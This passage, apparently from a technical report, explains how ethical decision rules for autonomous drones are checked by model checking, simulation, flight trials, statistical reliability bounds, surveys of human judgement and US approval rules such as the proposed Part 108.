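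Suppose a delivery drone's program stores three yes-or-no facts: whether the battery is critical, whether the link works, and whether the camera has detected a person on the path below. The property to check is that the drone never lands on the path when it has detected somebody there. A programmer included the check for people in the code for a working link but forgot it in the code for a lost one. Testers who always keep the link on will never see the fault. A model checker tries all eight combinations of the three facts and finds the one that fails, in which the battery is critical, the link is lost and a person is on the path. It also prints the steps that lead there, called a counterexample, so the programmer knows where to look.

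A drone could satisfy this property by never landing. Engineers therefore also write properties that require something to happen eventually, such as "if the battery is critical, the drone eventually lands".

Humphrey and Muñoz (2024), in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, explain how to interpret the results. If the search finishes without finding a counterexample, the property holds for the whole model. If it runs out of time or memory first, the result is inconclusive. A counterexample may come from a mistake in the property or the model rather than a flaw in the drone's design.

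Because no computer can list every physical outcome of a landing, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) proposes checking only that the program never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. The program "believes" a statement if it has stored it as true. A computer can check every choice because the number of choices is finite, but the proof doesn't cover whether the stored statements are correct.

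### What the Ethan proof covers

For a ranked policy, the main property is that the software breaks a rule only when it has nothing better left to try:

*If the chosen plan might break rule r, every untried plan might break a rule at least as serious as r.*

Dennis and colleagues checked four versions of this property, each covering one rule, on Ethan's intruder scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and the lawful right turn has failed.

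| Rule the chosen plan might break | Every untried plan must risk breaking at least one of these |
|---|---|
| Turn right (rank 2) | Any of the four rules |
| 500-foot rule (rank 2) | 500-foot rule, objects on the ground, aircraft |
| Do not hit objects on the ground (rank 3) | Objects on the ground, aircraft |
| Do not hit an aircraft (rank 4) | Aircraft |

Ethan would fail the last check if it returned to base before trying the left turn, because returning to base risks hitting an aircraft. The planner's label for the left turn lists only a breach of the right-turn rule.

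During the search, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point and each plan could succeed or fail, so the checker covered every order in which Ethan might try the plans. All four properties held. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

These four properties are weaker than Ethan's full ranking. After the left turn fails, Ethan correctly returns to base instead of making an emergency landing, which would risk two further breaches. A faulty agent that chose the landing would still pass all four checks, because the untried option, returning to base, risks hitting an aircraft, and that risk appears in every row of the table. Dennis and colleagues note that similar properties can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option, and a team that copies the method should check those properties too.

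Who writes the right-hand column also matters. Software with a reversed ranking, like the printed brake-failure code described earlier, still follows its own policy, so it will pass the check if the team generates the column from that code. If a second person writes the column from the approved document instead, the check will fail when the drone heads straight for the manned aircraft, because turning left would not have risked hitting an aircraft.

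The proof covers one emergency with three alternative plans and assumes that the hand-written ethical labels on those plans are correct. Dennis and colleagues had to store extra beliefs in the agent just for the check. They considered this undesirable because such additions can affect how the program runs. They did not determine how well the method would scale to a larger program.

### The Rules of the Air, and faults that flights missed

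Ethan's designers assumed that its ordinary plans already followed the Rules of the Air. Matt Webster and his colleagues studied how to check that. The maker of a manned aircraft can assume a qualified crew, so it doesn't have to certify the pilot. When software makes the pilot's decisions, its maker has to show that those decisions are the ones a pilot should make.

*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) checks an aircraft's decisions against three rules: turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, make all turns to the left near an airfield unless told otherwise, and do not taxi without permission. Checking a simple model of those decisions took milliseconds per rule. Checking a more capable version, written as an agent with 44 plans, took minutes or hours.

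To see whether the checker was useful, researchers planted a typical programming mistake by removing the priority that collision avoidance had over following the route. The checker found the mistake, which would have made an aircraft near an airfield start turning right to avoid an intruder and then turn left to follow its route.

The team then made the program account for what the other pilot seemed about to do. If the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably going to turn left, and the unmanned aircraft is safer turning left too. This breaks the literal rule, so the better program would have failed the original property. The team replaced that property with separate ones for an intruder that intends to turn left, one that intends to turn right and one whose intention is unknown.

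Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, extended the work to 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. One property required the program to delete each fuel reading eventually, so that old and new readings would not be in memory together. The checker found that the program didn't always do so, because it received a fuel reading at three points in the flight but deleted one at only two. With two readings in memory, it might have used the wrong one and approved a route for which it had too little fuel.

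The team had already flown the program in a simulator but missed the error, because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel. The checker found it in under six minutes, after exploring 28 states. Once the team had corrected it, the checker took almost two hours and explored 365 states to confirm that the property held, because it had to finish the search.

Some of Webster and colleagues' translations from law into logic are loose. They used the same property for three different rules, on turning right, taking all possible measures to avoid a collision and not flying dangerously close: if the program believes there is an intruder, it eventually enters its emergency-avoidance phase. Whether the aircraft then turns right depends on the planner, which they assume is correct. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a program that waited a minute would pass. They point out that other checkers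 can express "within five seconds", and an emergency rule needs such a limit.

Humphrey and Muñoz applied model checking to ICAROUS, a NASA prototype. Like a rule layer, it has several responses, each with a trigger and a priority, and runs only the one with the highest priority. The response that should have started the flight plan after take-off never did, and the developers had added code to start it by hand. The checker showed that the program was waiting for a variable to change to "flight", but nothing ever changed it.

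Correcting this exposed another fault, in which the program repeatedly set the same flight plan. A third appeared when the higher-priority landing response interrupted the flight plan and skipped the steps that should have closed it down. A rule layer could easily have this third fault. If "avoid the helicopter" interrupts "land in the river", the drone must not keep a half-finished descent command in memory.

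Humphrey and Muñoz found these faults in a hand-written model of three components, then made the same changes in an experimental version of the code. That version passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests. The failed test involved the software that monitors other traffic, which the model did not include.

### Fifteen combinations of landing sites

Checks like these show that a program works as its designers intended. Scenarios with known right answers can test whether the intention was good. Dennis and Fisher describe such a test from their earlier work on Ethan with Slavkovik and Webster. The team added an empty field to the three bad landing sites in the low-fuel emergency, and a model checker tried every combination of available sites.

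Each site is either available or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 15 without the one where no site is available. The power-line field and the road rank equally here because their labels list only damage to property. Working through the combinations by hand gives these results.

| Available sites | Combinations | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field, with or without any others | 8 | Empty field |
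| Power-line field, with or without the field with people | 2 | Power-line field |
| Road, with or without the field with people | 2 | Road |
| Power-line field and road, with or without the field with people | 2 | Tie |
| Field with people only | 1 | Field with people |

The aircraft lands among people only when it has nowhere else to go, but few of these combinations test that priority. If the ranking were reversed, the aircraft would still land in the empty field in all eight combinations that include it, because landing there breaks no rule under either order. The error would change the result only in the three combinations that have no empty field and offer the field with people alongside the road, the power-line field or both. A team that tested a handful of typical cases, each with an empty field nearby, could miss it.

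The rule writers need to decide how to break the two ties. A check that the aircraft always chooses one of the least serious breaches will pass whichever tied site it picks. The choice may then depend on the order in which the planner lists the sites, which nobody has approved as a rule. The longer list of breaches in the 2013 paper resolves both ties in favour of the road.

Expected casualties would be a sensible tie-break, because they can distinguish a road with some traffic from a field that nobody enters. If the estimates are equal or missing, the drone should keep the site it is heading for, or take the nearest if it has not yet chosen. Otherwise it could switch back and forth between equal sites while losing height. A random choice would be fair to the people near both sites, but an investigator could not easily reproduce it.

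The team should add the tie-break to the checked properties and run all the combinations again. It can also use the checker to list every tie. If there are many, the rules are probably too broad.

### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher show how a proof can succeed while the rules are wrong. They use the example of the smart-home program that would not evacuate a burning house at night. In the program's model of the house, switching on the lights lets people see, people who can see will leave when told to, and people who leave are safe.

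The program applies the doctrine of double effect, so it forbids using a harmful result as the means to a good one. It also requires the total value of the results to be positive.

Turning on the lights and ordering an evacuation scores −1 for the electricity and +10 for people's safety, a positive total of 9. To test for a harmful means, the program removes one event from the chain and checks whether the good result disappears. Without the lights, nobody can see to leave, so nobody is safe. The lights are therefore a means to safety, and the program forbids the combination because it counts them as a harm. Ordering an evacuation in the dark doesn't help because nobody can find the way out, so forbidding the combination leaves the people in the burning house to save one unit of electricity.

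In the simplified version that Dennis and Fisher print, switching on the lights also breaks the condition that no intended result may be harmful, because the model lists the lights being on as an intended result. They now favour counting the electricity as a separate consequence, which would remove both objections because the lights themselves would have no negative value.

The software applied double effect exactly as the designers had written it, so a check of the code against those conditions would have passed. Such a check is called verification, and it shows that the software does what its specification requires. Validation is checking whether the specification is right for its purpose, and this one was not. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's questions for verification and validation, respectively: "Am I building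 the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

Dennis and Fisher doubt that it is enough for the people affected by written ethical rules to read and approve them, though this is one defence of such rules. They do not report asking anybody to approve the smart-home model, but they argue that many people would have missed its flaw, as they had themselves. The flaw appears only when somebody follows the whole chain, because each line looks reasonable: electricity costs something, safety is worth much more, and a good end should not depend on a harmful means.

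Similarly, if a drone's designers counted the noise of its alarm as a small harm, the drone could not sound the alarm to clear people from its only landing site.

A scenario property can catch this kind of flaw. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house always evacuated its occupants in a fire, day or night, under all other conditions. A daytime drill would not have revealed the problem, because people could see without the lights. For the drone, the property might be "if the only site within reach is occupied, always sound the alarm".

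Scenario checks would also help when rules change after approval. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system which learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and report any result that looks wrong. A drone that loads a local authority's rules, as in Warwick's imagined flight over Tulsa, could do the same before accepting them. Even Ethan's small checks took more than 20 seconds each, so the drone should run them before take-off or well before it reaches the boundary.

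Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose another way for people to test the rules. An inspector asks a robot why it can't go to a certain place, and the software tries the instruction without moving the robot and reports what blocked it. A resident with no knowledge of formal logic could ask a drone's software why it would not land on the school field. The proposal was a design, not a working system.

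### Where a proof stops

Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors were always accurate. If a camera misses a person, a drone can land on them without breaking any property about its beliefs. The team could instead let the model's camera make mistakes, but then "never land on a person" would fail, because there would always be some state in which the camera misses somebody.

It is more useful to know how often a site is occupied but the drone classifies it as clear. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster describe exporting an agent's states to other checkers, including PRISM, which can calculate the probability of an outcome. Suppose 5% of apparently suitable sites have a person on them and the camera misses one person in ten. The chance that a site is occupied and classified as clear is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The team can compare that with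 an agreed limit, although both input rates have to come from tests.

Software can be proved to follow its rules even when its labels or sensor data are wrong. But a team can check that the software chooses correctly for every possible set of labels. Dennis and Fisher describe such a check on a robot that used Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws as a test rule set. Under each law, one task could be labelled better than, worse than or equal to another. They confirmed that the robot broke the third law, which protects the robot itself, only when every alternative broke one of the first two. This shows that the comparison works whatever the labels are, but somebody still has to test the planner that produces them.

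Rules that include a distance are harder to check because the result depends on how accurately the model represents the aircraft's motion. To check the 500-foot separation rule, Webster and colleagues added the positions and speeds of two aircraft to their model. The closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but only 820 feet in a detailed flight simulator. The aircraft in the model changed heading instantly, while the one in the simulator turned at 0.83 degrees per second. Adding that turn rate reduced the model's closest approach to 929 feet. All three distances satisfy the 500-foot rule, so the conclusion held. If the limit had been 900 feet, the aircraft would have passed the check even in the improved model but broken the rule in the simulator.

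Adding physical detail to a model can also make a check less complete. In a simple model, the sensor reports either an intruder or no intruder, and the checker tries both. In a detailed model, the aircraft may follow paths that never trigger the sensor, so the checker never examines how the program responds to an intruder. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

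The number of states is the hardest limit to overcome. Each extra yes-or-no fact can double it, so ten facts give up to 1,024 combinations and 20 can give more than a million. Ethan's checks took about 0.4 seconds per state. At that rate, a million states would take nearly five days, and 30 facts could take more than 13 years. These figures are rough because many combinations may be unreachable and other checkers are much faster. But Humphrey and Muñoz used a fast checker on a small model and still could not finish checking that a drone passed all the waypoints of a short flight plan in order, even after greatly increasing the memory.

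Designers can reduce the number of states by storing less detail. A program that records "safe separation" instead of 541.2 feet has far fewer states, but designers can't use its model to test a rule about 500 feet. Grouping similar states can help a great deal when a system has a regular structure. Clarke, Grumberg and Long, cited by Webster and colleagues, used such a simplification to check a program with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states.

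Some systems from 2025 and 2026 work around these limits in flight. GSSI Robotics' firefighting code applies its rules to one set of sensor readings at a time, so it doesn't have to list every possible set. But nobody learns before take-off whether some combination of readings leads to a bad choice. The ground-collision monitor in Shield AI's 2025 flights can catch some dangerous choices that a planner makes from false information, though it still depends on its own sensors and terrain map. A monitor that compares one predicted distance with one limit has few enough states to check completely, which is a good reason to keep the last safeguard simple.

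## Testing the rules in simulation, in flight and against human judgement

Testing can measure how often the camera and the planner are wrong, which a proof cannot do. It also exposes problems that a model of the decisions leaves out, such as late commands, gusts and a damaged aircraft that turns too slowly. A sensible plan starts where mistakes do little harm and moves towards ordinary flying. The team repeats the early stages whenever it changes the software or the rules.

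### A test plan in five stages

| Stage | The team can move on when | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Every rule has one scenario that triggers it and one that narrowly doesn't, with expected answers | An emergency nobody listed |
| Software simulation | The rule layer gives every expected answer | Wrong priority when two hazards coincide |
| Simulation with the real flight computer | Decisions match the previous stage and meet their deadlines | Stale data, or a command the autopilot refuses |
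| Flights over an empty range with injected faults | The aircraft completes the right manoeuvre within the predicted space | Errors in position, or in the model of wind or damage |
| Record-only trials on ordinary flights | False activations stay below an agreed limit and reviewers can explain each one | Alarms in normal conditions that the catalogue left out |

Somebody other than the programmer should write the expected answer for each scenario before the first run, or the team will be tempted to accept whatever the software does. Scenarios work well in pairs that differ in one fact. To test the ten-metre landing rule from an earlier section, one scenario would put a person nine metres from the landing point and the other would put them at eleven. The software should reject the site only in the first.

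A catalogue of test cases can quickly become too large to run. Before a series of NASA flights, engineers identified more than 90,000 possible cases, as Neogi, Young and Dill report in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*. Only 472 were relevant failure cases, and 92 remained after the engineers removed duplicates. They ran those 92 using flight logs and a simulator, corrected the design errors and ran all 92 again, because a correction can break a case that used to pass. Cutting 90,000 cases to 472 requires judgement, so a second team should check a sample of the discarded cases.

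Language models can help fill the catalogue. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) describes agents that turn a short request, such as delivering emergency supplies in a natural disaster, into scenarios a simulator can run. The researchers checked the scripts against simple rules, for example that a missing person must have a valid location. These checks catch broken scripts, but a person still has to decide what the drone should do in each scenario.

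Smith's fuzzy landing system, described in an earlier section, was tested in software using the X-Plane flight simulator. The test scenario was an emergency landing with several options that had different ethical implications. The simulator was used to check that the system had carried out its decision correctly. A single scenario can show that the rules, the decision and the aircraft's controls work together, but it gives no failure rate.

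In the third stage, the simulator sends its data to the computer that will fly on the drone. Testers can freeze the satellite position reading for two seconds, drop camera frames or overload the processor, and check that the decision still arrives on time. They introduce similar faults in flight on the range, while a safety pilot stands by to disconnect the rule layer.

Some responses, such as shutting down the motors, would destroy the test aircraft. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, avoided this when they tested a system for ending the flight of stray test missiles. In September 2025 they put the system on a crewed NASA aircraft, which deliberately crossed virtual boundaries. The system issued its termination commands without the loss of the aircraft, and it also responded correctly to a simulated loss of GPS.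 A drone team could test a motor cut-off in the same way.

In record-only trials, the rule layer receives live data on ordinary flights and logs what it would have done, while the existing failsafes still handle any emergency. This is also the safest way to test an unproven layer in a real rescue, though the drone can still get in the rescuers' way. In one study, 20 of 21 robotics PhD students saw an ethical problem in a story about a university team taking an unready drone to a real rescue (*Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024)).

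### NASA's flights with automatic responses

The largest published test close to this plan is the pair of flight series at NASA's Langley Research Center described earlier. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues report 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022 in which the safety software only recorded data, and 54 more, up to October 2023, in which it could command the autopilot. The range was empty, so the team added simulated buildings and crowds to the software.

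The drone was to hover if it came within 50 feet of a virtual building, land at once if it had less than 200 seconds of battery left, and fly to an assigned landing point if it lost the pilot's radio link. When two hazards coincided, landing at once took priority over flying to the assigned point, which took priority over hovering. To avoid damaging a real motor, the team gave the software a constant wind speed of 8 metres per second, which made it treat a loss of control as at least "probable" throughout the flight.

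In flight F115, the safety software responded to six of seven abnormal events with the intended command. The autopilot's own failsafe responded to the other, a brief drop in the telemetry signal, by turning the drone towards a landing point. The pilot stopped the failsafe and waited about a minute for the signal to recover.

The pilot took over soon after each response, so these flights tested whether the software selected the right mode, not whether the drone would have landed safely. Ancel and colleagues accept that the virtual hazards gave good verification results but "did not achieve full validation".

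Another flight, F097, illustrates the gap. The drone was in a narrow corridor between two virtual buildings, over a dense virtual crowd. The prescribed response to the nearby buildings was to hover, and the response to the danger to the crowd was to land immediately. Landing had priority, so the drone began to descend. The software had followed its table, and the test counted as a success. But the motors and autopilot were working normally, and under the same table the drone flies away to an assigned landing point when the danger to people below is somewhat lower. Descending at once may be right if control is about to fail, because a slow landing does less harm than a fall. Otherwise, most pilots would surely fly clear of a real crowd before landing.

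### The Air Force watchdog

In July 2023 the US Air Force tested a simpler safeguard at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Programmers set the software flying a small unmanned plane, the Osprey MK III, to leave its permitted airspace. According to King's *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*, a watchdog program disconnected that software each time the plane was about to cross the boundary, then sent the plane to a safe point. The team made five flights in three days, for a total of 2.7 hours. Kucinski's *Air Force Tests Fully Autonomous UAS Control System* describes an earlier three-day test that used the same watchdog on a hand-launched drone.

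The watchdog can also change what the planning software perceives, so testers can create a hazard without endangering the plane. A team testing a rule layer could use this to simulate a swimmer during a flight over a real river.

Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* concluded that the plane's AI "made the right decision". This overstates the result, because the watchdog enforced a boundary without weighing harms against each other. A harder test would include a case where the plane should leave its airspace, for example to avoid a helicopter.

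### REBAR, and what an ethical score measures

In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) try to score ethical behaviour directly. Their benchmark starts with five principles from the US Department of Defense, which require a system to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They divide these into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours and finally 135 measures that software can read from a simulation. For example, a drone passes one measure for classifying vehicles if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that contain it.

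Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor that searched for military equipment and reported it. They ran 215 configurations, which varied the direction of approach, how well the equipment was hidden, and the number and distance of civilians. The published results cover five attributes. The drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy configurations. An average over the five attributes could have hidden this failure. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

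A drone that passes a measure earns the difficulty of that test, from 0 to 100, and its score for an attribute is the lowest difficulty among the measures it passed. In the published example, a drone that passes measures worth 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easiest one, its score rises to 50, but a separate confidence figure, the share of measures passed, falls from 100% to about 67%. Diller and colleagues chose this method to keep successes and failures separate, so the score is misleading without the confidence figure.

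The difficulty rating has a similar weakness because it rates each test by its easiest condition. In the example for classifying vehicles, the conditions are daylight, rain, fog and height. A flight in the thickest fog but no rain therefore gets the lowest difficulty rating, the same as a flight on a clear day. These conditions determine how well the drone can see but have little to do with how hard the moral choice is.

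REBAR measures whether a drone meets the criteria its designers chose. A high score is evidence of ethical conduct only if those criteria are right and the tests included cases in which following a rule would be wrong. People often make exceptions to rules in such cases. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) analysed 301 people's judgements about jumping a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. The stories included a customer with questions about next week's catering order and a technician who had to speak to the cashier before repairing the oven. A compliance test would penalise both equally for jumping the queue, whatever their reasons.

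A benchmark for civil drones should therefore include emergencies in which the right action breaks a lower-ranked rule. It should also report results for bystanders separately, so that a good navigation score cannot offset landing on someone.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a rule layer makes no mistakes in *n* trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would make this chance only 5%:

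(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is too high for small numbers of trials, so the table gives exact values.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A run of 300 trials without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim. The five watchdog flights had no failures, but if each counts as one trial, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Even if every response in NASA's 54 flights had been correct, the flights could not support an upper limit below 5.4%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 statement that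 seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

Shorter tests usually depend on an extra assumption. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula above gives 22, so anyone relying on 14 should say what other evidence justifies the smaller number.

If one trial fails, the team needs about 470 trials instead of 300 to show a failure rate below 1%. If the team corrects the fault, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested different software. Rerunning the same 300 scenarios until they all pass does not establish the rate either, because developers will have tuned the software to those scenarios. An independent tester should keep a separate set that the developers never see.

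The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a team tests ten landing sites 30 times each, with slightly different winds. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the site, the team has in effect run ten trials, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%. The report should state how many different sites, faults and crowds the team tested, as well as the number of runs.

Other evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a method, developed for driverless cars, that starts with how many similar systems that had passed the same kind of proof later turned out to be free of safety faults. Rule layers have almost no such record, so for now a proof of the ranking should reduce the number of trials only modestly.

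### Rare emergencies and the search for hard cases

The trials must also be representative, with each kind of emergency appearing as often as it does in service. Suppose a delivery drone needs a forced landing once in 10,000 flights. Observing 300 real forced landings would take three million flights, or more than eight years for a fleet making 1,000 flights a day. The team therefore has to create emergencies and guess how common each kind is in service.

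That guess can decide the result. Suppose the rule layer fails in 0.1% of ordinary emergencies and 20% of hard ones, such as a motor failure over a crowd at dusk. If hard cases make up 1% of all emergencies, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.20 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If they make up 5%, the rate is about 1.1%, and the same software no longer meets a 1% limit. Reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of emergency avoids most of the problem, because anyone with better data on how often each occurs can recalculate the total.

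Random sampling may still miss the hard cases, so engineers also search for them. The search program runs a scenario, measures how close the drone came to an accident, alters the scenario and keeps the changes that bring the drone closer to one. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes a tool called Surrealist that recreates real drone flights in simulation and then generates harder versions. Surrealist's developers helped start a competition for programs that generate drone tests, and *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) lists editions in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

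For a rule layer, the search could vary the positions of people, the wind and the faults until the drone chooses a site that the reviewers would reject. If it finds 40 bad choices in 1,000 runs, the failure rate isn't 4%, because the search favours scenarios likely to cause failures. A better search program would find more failures in the same software. Each failure is still useful, because the team can correct it and add the scenario to the catalogue.

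### Missed emergencies and false activations

A rule layer can fail to act in an emergency, or act when there is none. These errors need separate rates because the first is measured as a share of emergencies and the second as a share of ordinary flights.

Testers measure missed emergencies by injecting faults at known times and counting the cases in which the layer does nothing, acts too late or makes the wrong choice. They measure false activations using the record-only trials, in which reviewers who cannot see the layer's output watch flight recordings and decide whether each shows an emergency. The reviewers should examine every activation, every flight in which a pilot or failsafe stepped in, and a random sample of uneventful flights.

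Even a low rate of false activations can produce more unnecessary landings than necessary ones, because emergencies are much rarer than ordinary flights. Suppose again that one flight in 10,000 has a real emergency and that the layer falsely triggers a landing once in 1,000 flights. In 10,000 flights, it will trigger about ten unnecessary landings and at most one necessary landing.

The casualty figures from the forced-landing section show how much harm false activations can do. Expected casualties were 0.0048 for an uncontrolled fall onto the housing and 0.00057 for a damaged drone heading for the car park, so the layer prevents about 0.0042 expected casualties in the one real emergency. A healthy drone landing in the car park by mistake adds 0.00048, so ten such landings add 0.0048. On these illustrative figures, the layer would do slightly more harm than good. With one false activation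 in 10,000 flights, it would be clearly worthwhile.

The layer must complete 30,000 flights without a false activation to support a claim of fewer than one in 10,000 flights. This is a realistic target for a record-only trial, since a fleet making 200 flights a day would reach it in five months. By the same calculation, the six Safe2Ditch flights without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39% per flight.

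False activations can also lead to missed emergencies, because people switch off systems they don't trust. Sandboxx reports that some F-16 pilots turned off the automatic ground-collision system because of "nuisance pull-ups", in which it reacted to obstacles that weren't there. Making a system less sensitive reduces false activations but causes it to miss more emergencies, so a manufacturer must report both rates for the same settings. Otherwise, it could quote the miss rate of a sensitive version and the false-activation rate of a less sensitive one.

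### Asking people whether the rules are right

Even a layer with very low error rates may have bad rules, because the people who wrote the rules also supplied the expected answers. The team should therefore give a set of scenarios to pilots, rescuers and members of the public. Pilots can say whether a manoeuvre is realistic, rescuers can say what would help or obstruct their work, and members of the public can say which risks they consider unfair.

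Participants should answer alone, before they see the layer's choice or each other's answers. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) found in an experiment with 2,159 people that judgements depend partly on how divided and how certain a group appears to be. Participants should also answer twice, once with only the information and time the drone would have, and once with the full facts and plenty of time. If their two answers differ, the drone may need a better sensor rather than a different rule.

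The options a survey offers also matter. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared judgements of dilemmas with two options and with four, where the added options were a compromise and one that reframed the problem. A drone survey should at least offer "none of these", since a rescuer may think of an action the designers missed, such as dropping a light beside a victim before flying on.

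Answers can also depend on whose viewpoint people take. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* assigned 848 people the viewpoint of a pedestrian, a passenger or an observer. About a quarter chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, but the share varied between groups. For a drone, the survey should ask some participants to imagine being on the ground below and others to imagine being the waiting customer.

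### What studies of drone emergencies have found

Only a few studies have examined human judgement about drones in emergencies. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) put Air Force cadets and civilian students in a drone simulator and asked them to choose between one potential victim and five. Participants were less willing to sacrifice the one when that person had a higher social "value", especially on military missions. The pattern differed on firefighting missions, so a team writing rules for a fire service should not base them on military or driving dilemmas. The team should also avoid copying human choices directly, because participants favoured "valuable" victims and a civil drone should not rank people by status.

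In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. The software left six, four, two or one of the actions available, and in the first nine situations it never removed the correct one. People with one action available decided faster and more accurately than the others, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Reducing the choice from six actions to two made no significant difference to accuracy.

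Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the tenth situation, all the actions led to a crash, although some looked plausible. The participants were not experienced drone supervisors, so pilots might do better. Even so, a team should not assume that a person offered a single option will notice when it is wrong. The exercise with planted errors, described in the disaster-response section, can measure how often people notice.

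Tests with rescuers need to be closer to a real incident. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) describes two field trials in which the researchers let firefighters and other participants believe that the drone was flying by itself. Each trial included 11 bystanders, and six people played victims in both. The drone often reached the scene before any firefighter, which raised questions about its authority and how the public would see it. The people playing victims came from the fire departments, so they probably knew more about rescues than an ordinary casualty would.

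### When people disagree

Some disagreements are about facts. If pilots think a damaged drone can reach the field and engineers think it can't, a test flight can show who is right. Others arise because people have different information, and the team can then share the missing facts and ask again.

The rest are disagreements about values, and a majority vote is a poor way to settle them. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that rules derived from majority intuition can discriminate systematically against vulnerable minorities. If 80% of residents want drones to land on the one allotment that the other 20% use, following the vote would put the risk mainly on that 20%. Public approval can also mislead. In *Trusting the Sky*, Wang (2025) distinguishes acceptance, meaning that people are willing to have drones overhead, from ethical acceptability, which requires an argument about what they ought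 to accept.

A practical method is to sort the scenarios by how much people agree on them. If nearly all the pilots, rescuers and residents choose the same answer, and that answer is within the regulator's limits, the scenario can become a pass-or-fail test. If they are split, the team should send the competing answers and the reasons for them to whoever has authority over the relevant rule.

The groups must be large enough to show that agreement is real. *Controversy and Group Certainty* reports 4,318 judgements on 135 dilemmas, or about 32 for each. With 32 answers, a 60% majority has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the wider public might favour the other option. For a handful of serious landing decisions, 400 answers each would reduce the margin to about five points. The team should also ask the same people some of the questions again a month later. If people contradict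 their own earlier answers 15% of the time, a rule layer that differs from their answers in 15% of cases may match their judgements as well as they do themselves.

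## Approval, records and responsibility

A team with agreed rules and good test results still needs permission to fly. Neither the American proposal for long-distance drone flights nor the risk assessment that European authorities use requires ethical rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest, because its draft guidance on artificial intelligence includes an ethics assessment. For now, a developer would have to present a rule layer as safety software and show which existing requirement it helps to meet.

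### Part 108 in the United States

American operators currently need a waiver to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight. Part 108 would replace most of these waivers with a standing rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its proposal in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to finalize it. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House office that reviews regulations received the final rule on 10 July and still had it as the deadline approached. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, a transport department official told an industry event that "what's been out in the public is very much what's coming". The proposal is therefore the best guide to the final rule, though details may change.

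*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes the proposal as performance-based, meaning that it sets required results and leaves much of the method open. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would need "procedures in cases where the communications with the drone are lost", and staff called flight coordinators would "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". The fact sheet does not specify what the procedures should protect first, so an operator could propose a fixed return home or a ranked policy.

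Some of the proposed limits would settle where a drone may fly before take-off, leaving the rule layer less to decide in flight. Drones could fly over people but not over concerts, sporting events or crowded parks, and the restrictions would tighten as population density rose.

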